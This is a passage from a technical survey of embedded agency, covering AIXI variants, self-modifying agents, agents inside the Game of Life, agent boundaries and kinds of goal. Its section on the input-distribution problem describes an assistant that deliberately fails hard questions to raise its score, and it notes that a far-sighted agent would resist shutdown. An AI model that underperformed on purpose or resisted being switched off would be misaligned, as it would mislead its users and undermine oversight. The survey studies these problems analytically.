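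A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which the first player wins if the two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, and either could win every round by changing its policy. Neither changes, because each has a prior that makes it almost certain that any deviation would bring zero reward forever. Priors of this kind can also keep AIXI on a mediocre policy.

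One remedy for insufficient exploration is *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The random choice makes the agent explore. In any computable environment with several agents, if they all do this, the probability that each is playing nearly its best response approaches 1. "Best" here means best from the current history onwards, so an agent counts as playing perfectly even if its exploration has led to a state where every later reward is 0.

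### Agents that predict their own actions

With the oracle, an agent can model an equal, but it still treats its own choice as separate from everything else. This matters if the equal is an exact copy. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other copy does, defecting earns 1 more, so an agent that holds the other's policy fixed defects. Its copy does the same, and both get 1.

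The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* do not hold the other's policy fixed. Their hypotheses are *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its percepts. AIXI changes its beliefs only when a percept arrives. These agents also update on what they themselves do, giving each universe $\lambda$ the new weight

$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

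where $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes. Universes that predicted the action gain weight. If the same universes also predict that a copy elsewhere will act alike, the agent's action becomes evidence about the copy.

Suppose the agent thinks that its opponent is a copy with probability $c$, and otherwise an unrelated player who cooperates with probability $q$. Suppose also that its own move gives it no information about which of these is true. Its expected rewards are

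$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cooperate:}&\quad 2c + (1-c)\,2q\\
\text{defect:}&\quad c + (1-c)(1+2q)
\end{aligned}$$

The difference is $2c - 1$, so the agent cooperates if it thinks a copy more likely than not, whatever the value of $q$.

This is *evidential* decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Supporters of its main rival, *causal* decision theory, count only what an action brings about, and they object that cooperating does nothing to make the other copy cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replies that shared code is a real connection between the two choices, and that a good predictor should not ignore it. A prior that favours simplicity accounts for this connection automatically, because a universe with one program running twice takes fewer bits to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs.

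An agent that predicts its own actions does not necessarily treat them as evidence about what a copy of it will do. Self-AIXI, an earlier variant, predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it cannot infer a copy's action from its own. A conventional agent that sees the other player's move as part of its percepts could still learn to cooperate in a repeated game if its prior favoured an environment that copies its moves. It would then behave like an agent that does treat its actions as evidence, though it would be wrong about why the moves match.

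The main guarantee again requires a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives positive weight to the true universe. The agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, then almost surely converge to the true probabilities. But the true universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its prior and on how it plans. Changing the prior therefore also changes which universe is the true one, whereas AIXI's true environment does not depend on its prior.

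*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers two constructions that supply the grain of truth. The first extends reflective oracles to universes. It allows agents with different priors and unlimited planning, but if a program might never produce an output, the oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1. The second is a new oracle that answers questions about $\rho$, an average over programs that can consult the same oracle. It leaves the missing probability out, as ordinary universal prediction does, but all agents must share one prior, and each can plan only a limited number of steps ahead before relying on a prediction of its own later behaviour. No ordinary program could compute either oracle exactly.

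Even with a grain of truth, the agents' long-run behaviour may be poor. An agent that is sure it won't take an action would have to divide by zero to evaluate it, as Emmy did. The framework avoids this by requiring $\rho$ to give every history some positive probability, for instance by including a universe in which everything happens at random. The agent then has a prediction for every action, but its predictions for actions it never takes come from the prior, and nothing corrects them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the agents approach a state in which each acts optimally given its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. It also proves that, in any environment, any set of deterministic policies can form such a state under some beliefs. The same is true of conventional agents that are uncertain about their rewards. Whether two copies end up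 cooperating therefore depends on their priors and on how much they explore. Adapting Thompson sampling to these agents remains future work.

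## Agents stored in and computed by their environment

In the models above, a predictor who has read an agent's program can exploit it but cannot change it. Real agents lack this protection. A thermostat stores its program and past readings as electric charge on a chip, and heat, a power surge or a technician can alter both. A model can remove the separation between agent and environment in stages. The environment first reads the agent's program, then changes its memory, then changes the program, and finally runs it. An environment that can only read the program can already single out one agent, so no agent does as well as every other in every environment. Once the environment can change the agent's memory, the agent must also account for changes to itself.

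### Memory and programs that the environment can change

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, treat the agent's memory as part of the environment, so the environment can rewrite it. They show that in some such environments only random behaviour is optimal. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes one of their cases, in which every deterministic agent earns a reward of 0 at every step, while an agent that chooses at random among $n$ actions earns $1/n$ on average.

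For example, an environment might offer two actions, A and B, and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent whose memory persisted could alternate between them and get 1 every time. But this environment resets the agent's memory to its initial contents after each step, so a deterministic agent repeats the same action and gets no reward. An agent that takes A with probability $p$ changes its action with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. The best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin, which gets an average reward of 1/2 per step.

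An agent might try to detect such tampering by checking whether its program would have produced the actions in its memory, much as the reality check does. This fails because an empty memory is consistent with any program. Hibbard concludes that an agent cannot always be certain whether something has changed its memory, and suggests a partial remedy. If the agent has a little memory that the environment can neither read nor write, it can keep cryptographic keys there and use them to authenticate the rest. The embedded agent then has a small dualistic part, which it has a reason to guard.

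In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let the environment read and write the agent's program as well. This makes the agent mortal, since the environment can replace its program with one that does nothing.

### From a proposed program to a computed one

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring embed the agent fully in its environment, starting from a dualistic agent that can rewrite itself. At each step, the agent's policy must output an action and the policy to use next, within a fixed number of computing steps and a fixed amount of memory. If it does not finish, a default takes effect. The idea of such limits comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, which asks for the best program that a given machine can run.

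A *space-embedded* agent keeps its program and memory in the environment, but a separate computer of unlimited speed still runs the program. At step $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ proposes a successor $\pi'_t$ to the environment. The environment returns the policy that will run next, $\pi_{t+1}$, which may be the proposal, a corrupted copy of it or something unrelated. The model doesn't need separate actions and observations, because the environment can read whatever the agent writes in its own memory and can write its reply there. For example, a robot's command to its arm and the picture from its camera are both parts of the stored data.

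Let $g_t$ be the record of all policies and proposals up to step $t$. The value of the current policy is then

$$V(\pi_t, g_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid g_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(g_t\,\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, g_t)\big]$$

The outer sum averages over what the agent might propose, and the inner sum averages over what the environment might produce from that proposal. Such an agent can in principle predict changes to itself, such as its engineers installing a new sensor along with the code to use it. AIXI cannot predict such changes because its program is not part of any world it considers.

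The separate computer is the last piece of dualism. It could run a program that needs more computing power than the whole world contains, or even an uncomputable one. A *space-time-embedded* agent has no such computer, because the environment runs the program. The probability of a proposal, $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, therefore becomes one more probability that the environment supplies. Both factors in the formula now describe the environment, so Orseau and Ring combine them, merge the two half-steps into one and renumber. What remains is

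$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi_t$ is everything in the agent's part of the world at step $t$, including its program, its memory and any data that the rest of the world has written there.
- $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of these contents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including step $t$.
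- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world produces the contents $\pi_t$ after that sequence.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility function, which gives the sequence so far a score between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The weights add up to 1 over all steps, so the value stays finite.
- $V(\pi_{1:t})$ is the value of everything that comes afterwards.

The product formula for a dualistic agent had one factor for the policy and one for the environment. Here there is only $\rho$, and the agent has no step of its own. It still makes a difference to what happens, because different first programs lead to different probabilities for everything after them. The optimal agent is the first program with the highest value:

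$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs at most $\tilde l$ bits long. Without this limit, the best first program might be infinitely long, since a designer could always add instructions for one more situation. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits the programmers are ready to write. Later programs need no length limit because they are produced by the world rather than chosen by anyone, and a program that spreads into neighbouring memory may become longer than $\tilde l$. Computing time needs no limit either, because the world determines how much computation the program gets.

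Suppose a thermostat's program sits on a chip that is exposed to power surges. Program A controls the temperature perfectly and scores 1 at every step, but a surge wipes it with probability 0.1 per step, after which the score is 0 for good. Program B uses part of its memory for a backup copy. It controls the temperature less well and scores only 0.6, but the probability of losing it is 0.01 per step. With weights $\gamma_t = 0.1 \times 0.9^{t-1}$, a program that scores $c$ and survives each step with probability $s$ has the value

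$$V = c\sum_{t=2}^{\infty} 0.1\,(0.9\,s)^{t-1} = \frac{0.09\,c\,s}{1-0.9\,s}$$

This is 0.43 for A and 0.49 for B. A dualistic model, in which nothing can happen to the program, sets $s = 1$ and gives 0.90 for A and 0.54 for B. A designer who used that model would strongly prefer A, even though B is better.

### A goal that appears nowhere in the agent

Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. This rule produces some durable patterns. The best known is the *glider*, a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

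The designer of an agent in this world sets the initial state of a square of cells. If $\tilde l$ is 10,000 bits, the square measures 100 by 100. The cells outside it may be in any state. The square contains a particular pattern, the agent's "heart", and $u$ is 1 as long as the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders that arrive from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one with the highest expected weighted survival, which roughly means that its heart survives longest on average. If the square is large enough, it may contain machinery that detects gliders, learns where they come from and avoids them.

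The utility function determines which square is best, but the square's cells need not encode it or any instruction to protect the heart. Unlike a reward maximiser, the square does not receive its score as an input. A ring of patterns that happen to absorb gliders could score as well as a mechanism that predicts gliders and plans around them. An engineer who read every cell might therefore still not learn what goal the designer had in mind when choosing them.

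Orseau and Ring conclude that genuine choice lies with whoever writes the first program, since everything later follows from the world's computation. The programmers are part of that world too, so their choice also results from its initial conditions.

The framework also avoids a difficulty with self-reference. When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation itself changes the world by using time, memory and energy, so the agent's prediction would have to include the act of predicting. The definition of $\pi^*$ does not require any agent to solve this problem, because it simply assigns a value to every possible first program. The best program deals with self-reference only as far as that helps. Anyone who wants to build such a program still faces the difficulty. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein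 and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model to study agents that accept a change to their own program only if they can prove something about it. If the agent's proof system is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent cannot approve even obviously good ones.

### Where the probabilities come from

Hibbard calls the framework elegant but objects that it gives no way to work out the numerical values of $\rho$. A dualistic agent can estimate its environment from its observations, but this framework has no observations as such, and so no rule for learning from them. Hibbard concludes that it cannot serve as the basis for designing embedded agents. Hibbard's alternative keeps actions and observations, and the agent learns a model of itself from its own history so that it can estimate the value of more computing power. Orseau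 and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into" $\rho$, by which they mean the universe we live in.

They do suggest a way to fill it in when discussing the dualistic agent they start from. One can give $\rho$ definite values by taking a universal mixture like AIXI's and biasing it with everything we know about the real world. With little bias, $\rho$ would favour a first program that can learn about whatever world it is in, and with more knowledge, it would favour a program made for our world.

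This reply answers the charge that $\rho$ has no definition, but nobody can compute the mixture. A designer who could evaluate the universal mixture would also not fit into any of the worlds in it, just as no world that AIXI considers can contain a second AIXI. This limit matters less here than it does for AIXI, which has to use the mixture itself, because real designers only approximate it, and a computable world can contain them and the agents they build. Hibbard's practical complaint still holds, since the formula defines the best program but gives no method for finding it. Orseau and Ring also concede that for narrow AI the framework may be a step backwards from Russell's, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations that engineers usually reason about.

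### Bodies that can change

A less radical approach keeps actions and sensors but makes them things that the agent can gain or lose. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis, defines an agent as a triple

$$\text{agent} = \langle \text{brain},\ \text{actions},\ \text{sensors} \rangle$$

The brain is a function that takes the latest reward, the sensor readings and the list of available actions, and returns an action together with the brain to use at the next step. Learning is therefore a change of brain. A transition function then takes the state of the world, all the agents and all their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents:

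$$T: (\text{state},\ \text{agents},\ \text{actions}) \mapsto (\text{state}',\ \text{agents}')$$

The new list may contain the same agents with an arm missing, a camera added or the memory erased. It may also be longer or shorter, since agents can be created or destroyed. No input comes from outside, so the whole system is a Markov chain, like the thermostat and its room. There are no episodes, so no reset undoes what has happened. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) describes a related scheme in which the capacities of the sensors, actuators and computer are variables that the agent's actions can change.

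In Miles's main test, an agent walks around a 10-by-10 grid with a few walls. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and returns the agent to its starting point. One square contains whisky. Stepping on it sets the agent's exploration rate, the share of steps on which it acts at random, to 0.9. The agent has five actions, so it then takes its preferred action on only 28% of steps, compared with 96% at the usual rate of 0.05. In an earlier version of the test, the effect wore off at the goal, but Miles makes it permanent.

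An ordinary Q-learner cannot avoid the whisky, because it would have to drink it to find out what it does, and by then it is too late, as with the two locked doors. Miles's algorithm, *just-copy-it*, tests modifications on a second body instead. The agent behaves like an ordinary Q-learner until it finds a square that would modify it. It then creates a clone that makes the modification, and stands still while it records the clone's rewards for 1,000 steps. The clone cannot make copies and avoids any further modifications. After the trial, the agent deletes the clone. If the clone's average reward was higher than the agent's own average before the trial, the agent accepts the modification. Otherwise, it avoids that modification from then on.

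Over runs of 20,000 steps, agents with just-copy-it collected far more reward than plain Q-learners, although each trial took up 5% of the run. In one run, the agent drank the whisky because its clone had happened to earn more after drinking it. Rewards in the grid are sparse, so an average over 1,000 steps can be misleading, and if the agent was still learning before the trial, its earlier reward is a low baseline for judging the clone.

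Miles then added other squares. "Java" sets the exploration rate back to 0.05, and Miles reports that plain Q-learning learned to drink it and avoid the whisky. There may be a simpler explanation, since Q-learning estimates the value of actions as if it will always choose the best ones afterwards, regardless of how often it acts at random. A drunk agent wandering at random will eventually reach the java, and a sober one seldom strays from its path. "Soap" erases everything the agent has learned. Plain Q-learning did badly with soap in the grid because it also forgot what the soap had done, while just-copy-it learned to avoid it for good.

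The clones also identified useful changes. Agents accepted a lower exploration rate of 0.01, legs that move two squares at a time and a camera that sees further. But they consistently rejected a camera with a view of several cells in every direction, because it produced so many different views that a clone could not learn to use it within 1,000 steps. With a fixed trial period, an agent therefore rejects improvements whose benefits take longer to appear, and it would also accept changes whose harm comes later. Miles gives the example of a bomb that takes a million steps to go off.

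A second environment resembles a computer's file system. The agent is rewarded for sorting files. It earns one point for each line it sorts correctly and loses a tenth of a point for each swap. Three of the files are programs that change any agent that runs them. One adds a faster sorting method, one removes all sorting methods, and one erases what the agent has learned. Over 500,000 steps, just-copy-it acquired the faster method and avoided the other two programs. A Q-learner that could not run files did reasonably well with the slower method. A Q-learner that could run them soon lost its ability to sort and earned nothing more.

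These results depend on favourable conditions. Sensors warn the agent of any modification before it happens, the agent can clone itself, and harm to the clone cannot spread to the original. If soap erased the memory of every agent in the grid, testing it on a clone would also erase the original's memory. The experiments show that an agent can evaluate changes to itself by trying them on a copy, but not that it could recognise such changes without sensors that identify them.

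The model also keeps some dualism. Sensors, actions and brains are indivisible units, so if a stone cracks a camera, the model can only replace it with a different camera, which the brain treats as unfamiliar. The reward channel lies outside the world, where no agent can reach it. And because sensors can read other agents, the definition allows worlds that cannot exist. Miles describes two agents whose only sensors each report what the other's sensor reports. Neither reading can come first, and two coupled Mealy machines have the same problem. Miles suggests limiting the computing resources of brains and sensors, or building agents out of machine code, as in the 1984 game Core War, where two programs share a computer's memory and each tries to take control of the other.

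### An automaton inside the Game of Life

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski and colleagues start with a world that has no agents in it and ask when part of it counts as an agent. The world must be *universal*, meaning it can simulate any program, and *local*, meaning every cell follows the same rule and its next value depends on only finitely many nearby cells. The Game of Life meets both conditions. A cell's next value depends on the 3-by-3 block around it, its value two steps ahead on the 5-by-5 block, and its value $k$ steps ahead on a block of $(2k+1)^2$ cells.

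An *embedded automaton* consists of three groups of cells, which hold its input ($X$), its output ($Y$) and its internal state ($\Theta$). Write $x$, $y$ and $\theta$ for their contents. The automaton computes its output and its next internal state from the current input and internal state:

$$y = \pi(x;\theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x;\theta)$$

(Here $u$ is an update rule, not a utility function.) This is the earlier state machine, except that the world's rule now computes both functions, perhaps taking many world steps for each step of the automaton.

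Let $b^k(\Theta)$ be the *boundary* of the internal cells, meaning the cells outside $\Theta$ that can affect it within $k$ steps. The main condition is

$$b^k(\Theta) = X$$

for some $k$, so that everything that can reach the inside within one step of the automaton counts as its input. The proof that the usual model then applies is short. By locality, the internal state after $k$ steps depends only on the present contents of $\Theta$ and its boundary. The boundary is the input, so the next internal state is a function of $\theta$ and $x$, as the definition of $u$ requires. The output likewise depends only on $\theta$ and $x$, so the automaton amounts to a policy with an internal memory. The rest is a POMDP. Its states are the configurations of the entire world, its observations are the contents of $X$, its actions are the contents of $Y$, and the rule of the world gives the transitions.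 The automaton sees only $X$, so it observes the world only partially.

The condition is strict. Suppose the internal state occupies a 10-by-10 square. If the automaton takes one step for every step of the world, its input must be the ring of 44 cells around the square. If each of its steps takes 1,000 steps of the world, the input must include every cell within a distance of 1,000, which is more than four million cells. No robot has sensors that register everything that could reach its circuits before its next decision. The dualistic model is therefore accurate for a machine with a narrow input channel only while nothing reaches its internal state by another route.

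The agent may not survive even when the condition holds. If a glider crosses the ring and wrecks the machinery inside, the glider counts as an input and the debris as the new internal state. The proof still applies, although the square may no longer contain anything that people would call an agent.

One of Emmy's questions does have a definite answer in this model. To find out what would have happened if the automaton had produced a different output, one can overwrite the cells in $Y$ and let the world run on. This is always possible because the world's rule applies to every configuration, including those the world would never have reached by itself. But someone outside the world has to overwrite the cells, and doing so leaves any copy of the automaton elsewhere in the grid unchanged. An agent that regards its own choice as evidence about its copies would therefore want a different answer.

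### Interactivity

An embedded automaton is always smaller than its world. Its internal state has finitely many possible values, so, like Vardhan's finite machines, it cannot produce every behaviour. It also cannot be arbitrarily small or fast, so it never perceives the world in full detail. Lewandowski and colleagues propose *interactivity*, an objective meant to ensure that such an agent always has something left to learn, however large it is.

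Let $b_t = (x_t, y_t)$ be the agent's input and output at step $t$, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence, as in AIXI's weights. The interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$I_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

The first term is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour on its own, and the second is the complexity that remains once the past is known. Interactivity is high when the future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to 0 because both terms are small. An agent whose behaviour is 1,000 random bits also scores close to 0, because both terms are about 1,000. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity.

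They propose, as a thesis they call speculative, that interactivity measures an agent's capability for continually adaptive behaviour. A simple counterexample is an agent that plays back the same 1,000 random bits over and over. Its future takes about 1,000 bits to describe on its own but only a few once the past is known, so its interactivity is close to 1,000 bits even though it adapts to nothing.

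The version that they use in experiments does not have this problem. $K$ is uncomputable, so they replace it with the errors of a predictor that belongs to the agent and tries to forecast the agent's own behaviour. They run the predictor twice over the same short stretch of the future, once with its parameters frozen and once while it continues to learn:

$$\hat I_T = \sum_{k} \Big[\,(\text{error at step } t+k,\ \text{frozen})^2 - (\text{error at step } t+k,\ \text{learning})^2\Big]$$

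An agent that repeats itself soon scores 0, because the frozen predictor has already learned the pattern. An agent whose behaviour is pure noise also scores 0 on average, because learning doesn't improve the predictions. To keep the score high, the agent must keep behaving in ways that its predictor cannot yet forecast but can quickly learn to. The predictor can catch up if the policy stops changing, and if the predictor itself stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is 0. An agent with this objective therefore creates its own changing environment and must keep learning to score well.

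In the experiments, the agent's only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. The predictor was linear, and the policy was a neural network with up to four layers. At every step, the program simulated ten steps ahead, estimated the interactivity and adjusted the policy to increase it. Networks with a standard nonlinear function between the layers (ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0) soon lost their interactivity, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Networks without it (deep linear networks) sustained their interactivity, with actions that followed a slowly changing wave. Adding layers to these networks helped much more than widening them did.

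This is weak evidence about nonlinear networks in general. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that training through ten steps of a four-layer network is like training a 40-layer network, and that the resulting instability may explain part of the gap. The linear predictor may also have favoured linear policies, since it can predict their actions much more easily than those of a nonlinear network. The theory is about agents inside a larger world, but these experiments had no outside world, only feedback from the agent's outputs to its own next input.

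### Where the agent ends

The designer of an automaton in the Game of Life knows which cells belong to it, but someone who sees only the grid does not, and the formal definitions of agent and environment are of little help. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that these definitions are symmetric. The agent and the environment are each defined as a rule that gives probabilities for their outputs after each history, so swapping the names of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. By these definitions, one could equally call a room an agent that controls its thermostat.

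Even when the designer chooses the boundary, its position affects the mathematics. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers steps that process data before the agent learns from it, which can be counted as part of either the agent or the environment. Suppose a chip rounds each temperature to "cold" or "warm" before the learning program sees it. The value function has two entries if the chip belongs to the environment, but covers every temperature if the chip belongs to the agent. Standard analyses can give different performance guarantees in these two cases, even though the device is the same. For one common algorithm, Jiang develops an analysis that gives the same guarantee wherever the boundary lies.

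Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that no boundary that is fixed in advance will do. The usual model, which Biehl calls the perception-action loop, assigns one set of variables to the agent and another to the environment, once and for all. Biehl's test for such models is that a definition of agents must not exclude anything that some agents do, and it applies this test to three features that even a glider has:

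- A glider consists of several parts, spread over several cells and several moments. The perception-action loop allows this.
- A glider moves. After twelve steps it occupies none of its original cells, though we still call it the same glider. Living cells similarly replace their molecules. A fixed set of cells cannot represent this, but a list that names different cells at different times can.
- A glider could have taken another path, or never have existed, if the world had started differently. No list of cells that somebody draws up in advance can fit all these histories.

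Biehl concludes from the last point that an agent is a *spatiotemporal pattern*, meaning particular values in particular cells at particular times, rather than a set of variables. Which cells belong to the agent then depends on what happens. The usual agent-environment loop is a special case in which every possible assignment of values to a fixed set of variables counts as an agent.

This creates a new problem, because almost any collection of values is a pattern. Half a glider together with half of some distant object is one, and intuitively it is not a thing at all. Biehl's proposed criterion is that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. For a pattern $x$, take every way of splitting it into parts $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and compute

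$$\iota(x) = \min_{\text{splits}}\ \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_m)}$$

The pattern is an entity if $\iota(x)$ is positive. For example, suppose each of two cells is alive with probability 0.4, and both are alive with probability 0.3. If the cells were independent, both would be alive with probability 0.16. The ratio of 0.3 to 0.16 is 1.875 and its logarithm is about 0.9, so the live pair is an entity. If the cells were independent, the logarithm would be 0 and the pair would not be an entity.

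Biehl worked out complete examples only for systems of two variables. The criterion is hard to apply to anything larger, because a pattern of 10 cells has 115,975 possible splits (including the trivial one that leaves it whole) and a pattern of 20 cells has more than 50 trillion. Biehl acknowledges that the criterion also counts soap bubbles as entities. To be an agent, an entity must also perceive, act and pursue goals. Biehl defines perception and action for patterns but does not define pursuing a goal.

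The position of the boundary matters when someone specifies a goal for an embedded agent. In the Game of Life example, the agent and its heart may drift away from the cells where they started. A utility function that checks only the original cells would drop to 0 even though the heart is intact. A function that searches the whole grid for the pattern would still give 1 if gliders had destroyed the original and only a copy remained. Orseau and Ring's formula works with either function, so the designer has to decide whether the copy counts as the same agent.

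## What a goal can be defined over

Designers of ordinary machines also have to decide what a goal should score. The owner of a thermostat may want a warm house, a warm thermometer reading, or a heater that comes on after every cold reading. One thermostat usually does well on all three, so the choice matters only when something unusual happens, such as a candle burning under the sensor.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) lists the possibilities for a dualistic agent. A *Cartesian world model* has seven parts:

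$$(E,\ O,\ I,\ A,\ \text{observe},\ \text{orient},\ \text{execute})$$

$E$, $O$, $I$ and $A$ are the sets of environment states, observations, internal states of the agent, and actions. The other three parts are maps:

- *execute* gives the probabilities of the next environment state, given the current one and the action.
- *observe* gives the probabilities of the observation, given the environment state.
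- *orient* gives the probabilities of the agent's next internal state, given the observation and its current internal state.

This is a POMDP with internal states added and the reward and discount factor taken out. The agent itself supplies an eighth part, *decide*, which picks an action for each internal state. A goal can score members of any of the four sets, or it can score *decide*:

| What the goal scores | Example | What counts as doing well |
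|---|---|---|
| Environment states | Paperclip maximiser | Many paperclips exist |
| Observations | Video game player | The screen shows a high score |
| Internal states | "Happiness bot" | The agent is happy |
| Actions | "Twitch-bot" | The agent twitches, whatever follows |
| The decision rule | "HCH-bot" | The agent answers every question as a certain human adviser would, if the adviser could consult copies of the same set-up |

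The paperclip maximiser, the game player and the happiness bot choose actions for their effects. HCH-bot instead chooses its whole rule at once. If $C$ is the world model, it follows

$$\text{decide}^* = \arg\max_{\text{decide}}\ U(C + \text{decide})$$

A goal can also combine types. For example, someone who wants to reduce suffering but refuses to lie has a goal defined over both environment states and actions.

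### Being asked easier questions

Xu and Hubinger hope that goals over decision rules will be safer than goals over consequences, because an agent that only tries to implement a certain rule has less reason to take control of the world. But scoring a rule requires weighting each possible input. The natural choice is to weight each question by how often people ask it, which depends on how the agent answers.

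Suppose an assistant can answer 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly. If it does its best, half the questions people bring are hard, and it gets 79.5% right. If it deliberately fails every hard question, people learn to ask hard ones only 5% of the time, and it gets about 94% right. Xu and Hubinger call this the *input-distribution problem*. It has the same structure as performative prediction, since the way the assistant answers affects which questions it is scored on.

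They think the problem arises only if the agent regards its choice as determining what other instances of itself do, because people choose their questions based on how those instances have answered. An agent that plans ahead and meets the same people every day could also reach the higher score through ordinary cause and effect.

Their remedy is to treat the question as certain once it has arrived and to score only the answer, given that question. They concede that this reduces the agent's influence over its inputs but doesn't remove it. They also point out that scoring each answer given each internal state is mathematically the same as having a utility function over internal states and actions. A far-sighted agent with such a function would resist being switched off, because staying on would let it collect more approval later. The remedy therefore works only if the agent also ignores the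 future.

### Inferring the type from behaviour

An observer usually can't tell which type of goal an agent has. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. This suggests that she values the state of the world, but she would act the same way if she valued only her observations and found the sight of the entrance unbearable. Xu and Hubinger suggest using whichever description is simpler.

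They do give an example where behaviour seems to rule out one type of goal. The environment is a single switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone, and an optimal agent flips it at every step. An agent that valued only the position of the switch would leave it in the better position, so this agent must value something else.

A commenter on the post objected that a utility function that gives everything a score of 0 makes every behaviour optimal, so no observed run can exclude any type. Excluding one would require knowing every policy that is optimal for the agent, not just the one it followed. The reply was that the argument works if no two runs have the same utility, which seems plausible for a complicated utility function over few possibilities. But that assumption isn't enough, because Xu and Hubinger let utility depend on the time, and an agent that wants the switch on at odd steps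 and off at even ones will also flip it every time.

### A goal that no reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually works with a narrower kind of goal, a *Markov reward*, which assigns a number to each state and action regardless of what happened earlier. Some simple goals don't fit this form.

Suppose a heating system has two pumps, A and B. The owner wants one of them to do all the work so that a mechanic can service the other, and doesn't mind which. The controller picks a pump at the start of each day and each night, and day and night alternate whatever it does. Write $V(a,b)$ for the value of running pump $a$ by day and pump $b$ by night, starting in the morning:

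$$V(a,b) = \frac{R(\text{day},a) + \gamma\,R(\text{night},b)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The two acceptable policies are always A and always B. Adding up their values gives

$$V(A,A) + V(B,B) = V(A,B) + V(B,A)$$

because both sides contain the same four rewards with the same weights. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. So no reward function can rank them correctly, whatever the discount factor. Rewarding pump A, for example, makes "always A" the best policy but "always B" the worst.

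The owner could reward only pump A, since a reward function can make any single deterministic policy optimal. The limit matters when the designer wants to leave a choice open, perhaps because one pump may turn out to be noisy.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the opposite example, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. They also give the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid. They consider three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each, they prove that some task in some environment cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. This holds even if the designer can also choose the discount factor.

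Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on how strict the requirement is. If the owner wants pump A to run at least once every 24 hours, three of the four policies are acceptable. If all three must have the same value, the two pumps must earn equal rewards by day and equal rewards by night, which gives the unacceptable fourth policy that value too. If the acceptable policies only need a higher value than the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 whenever A runs is enough.

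A designer can find out whether a suitable reward function exists. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. Each demand that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. However, the designer must know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

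To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that tasks with no suitable reward are common among all possible tasks, but not how often designers meet them, because random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks that people want done.

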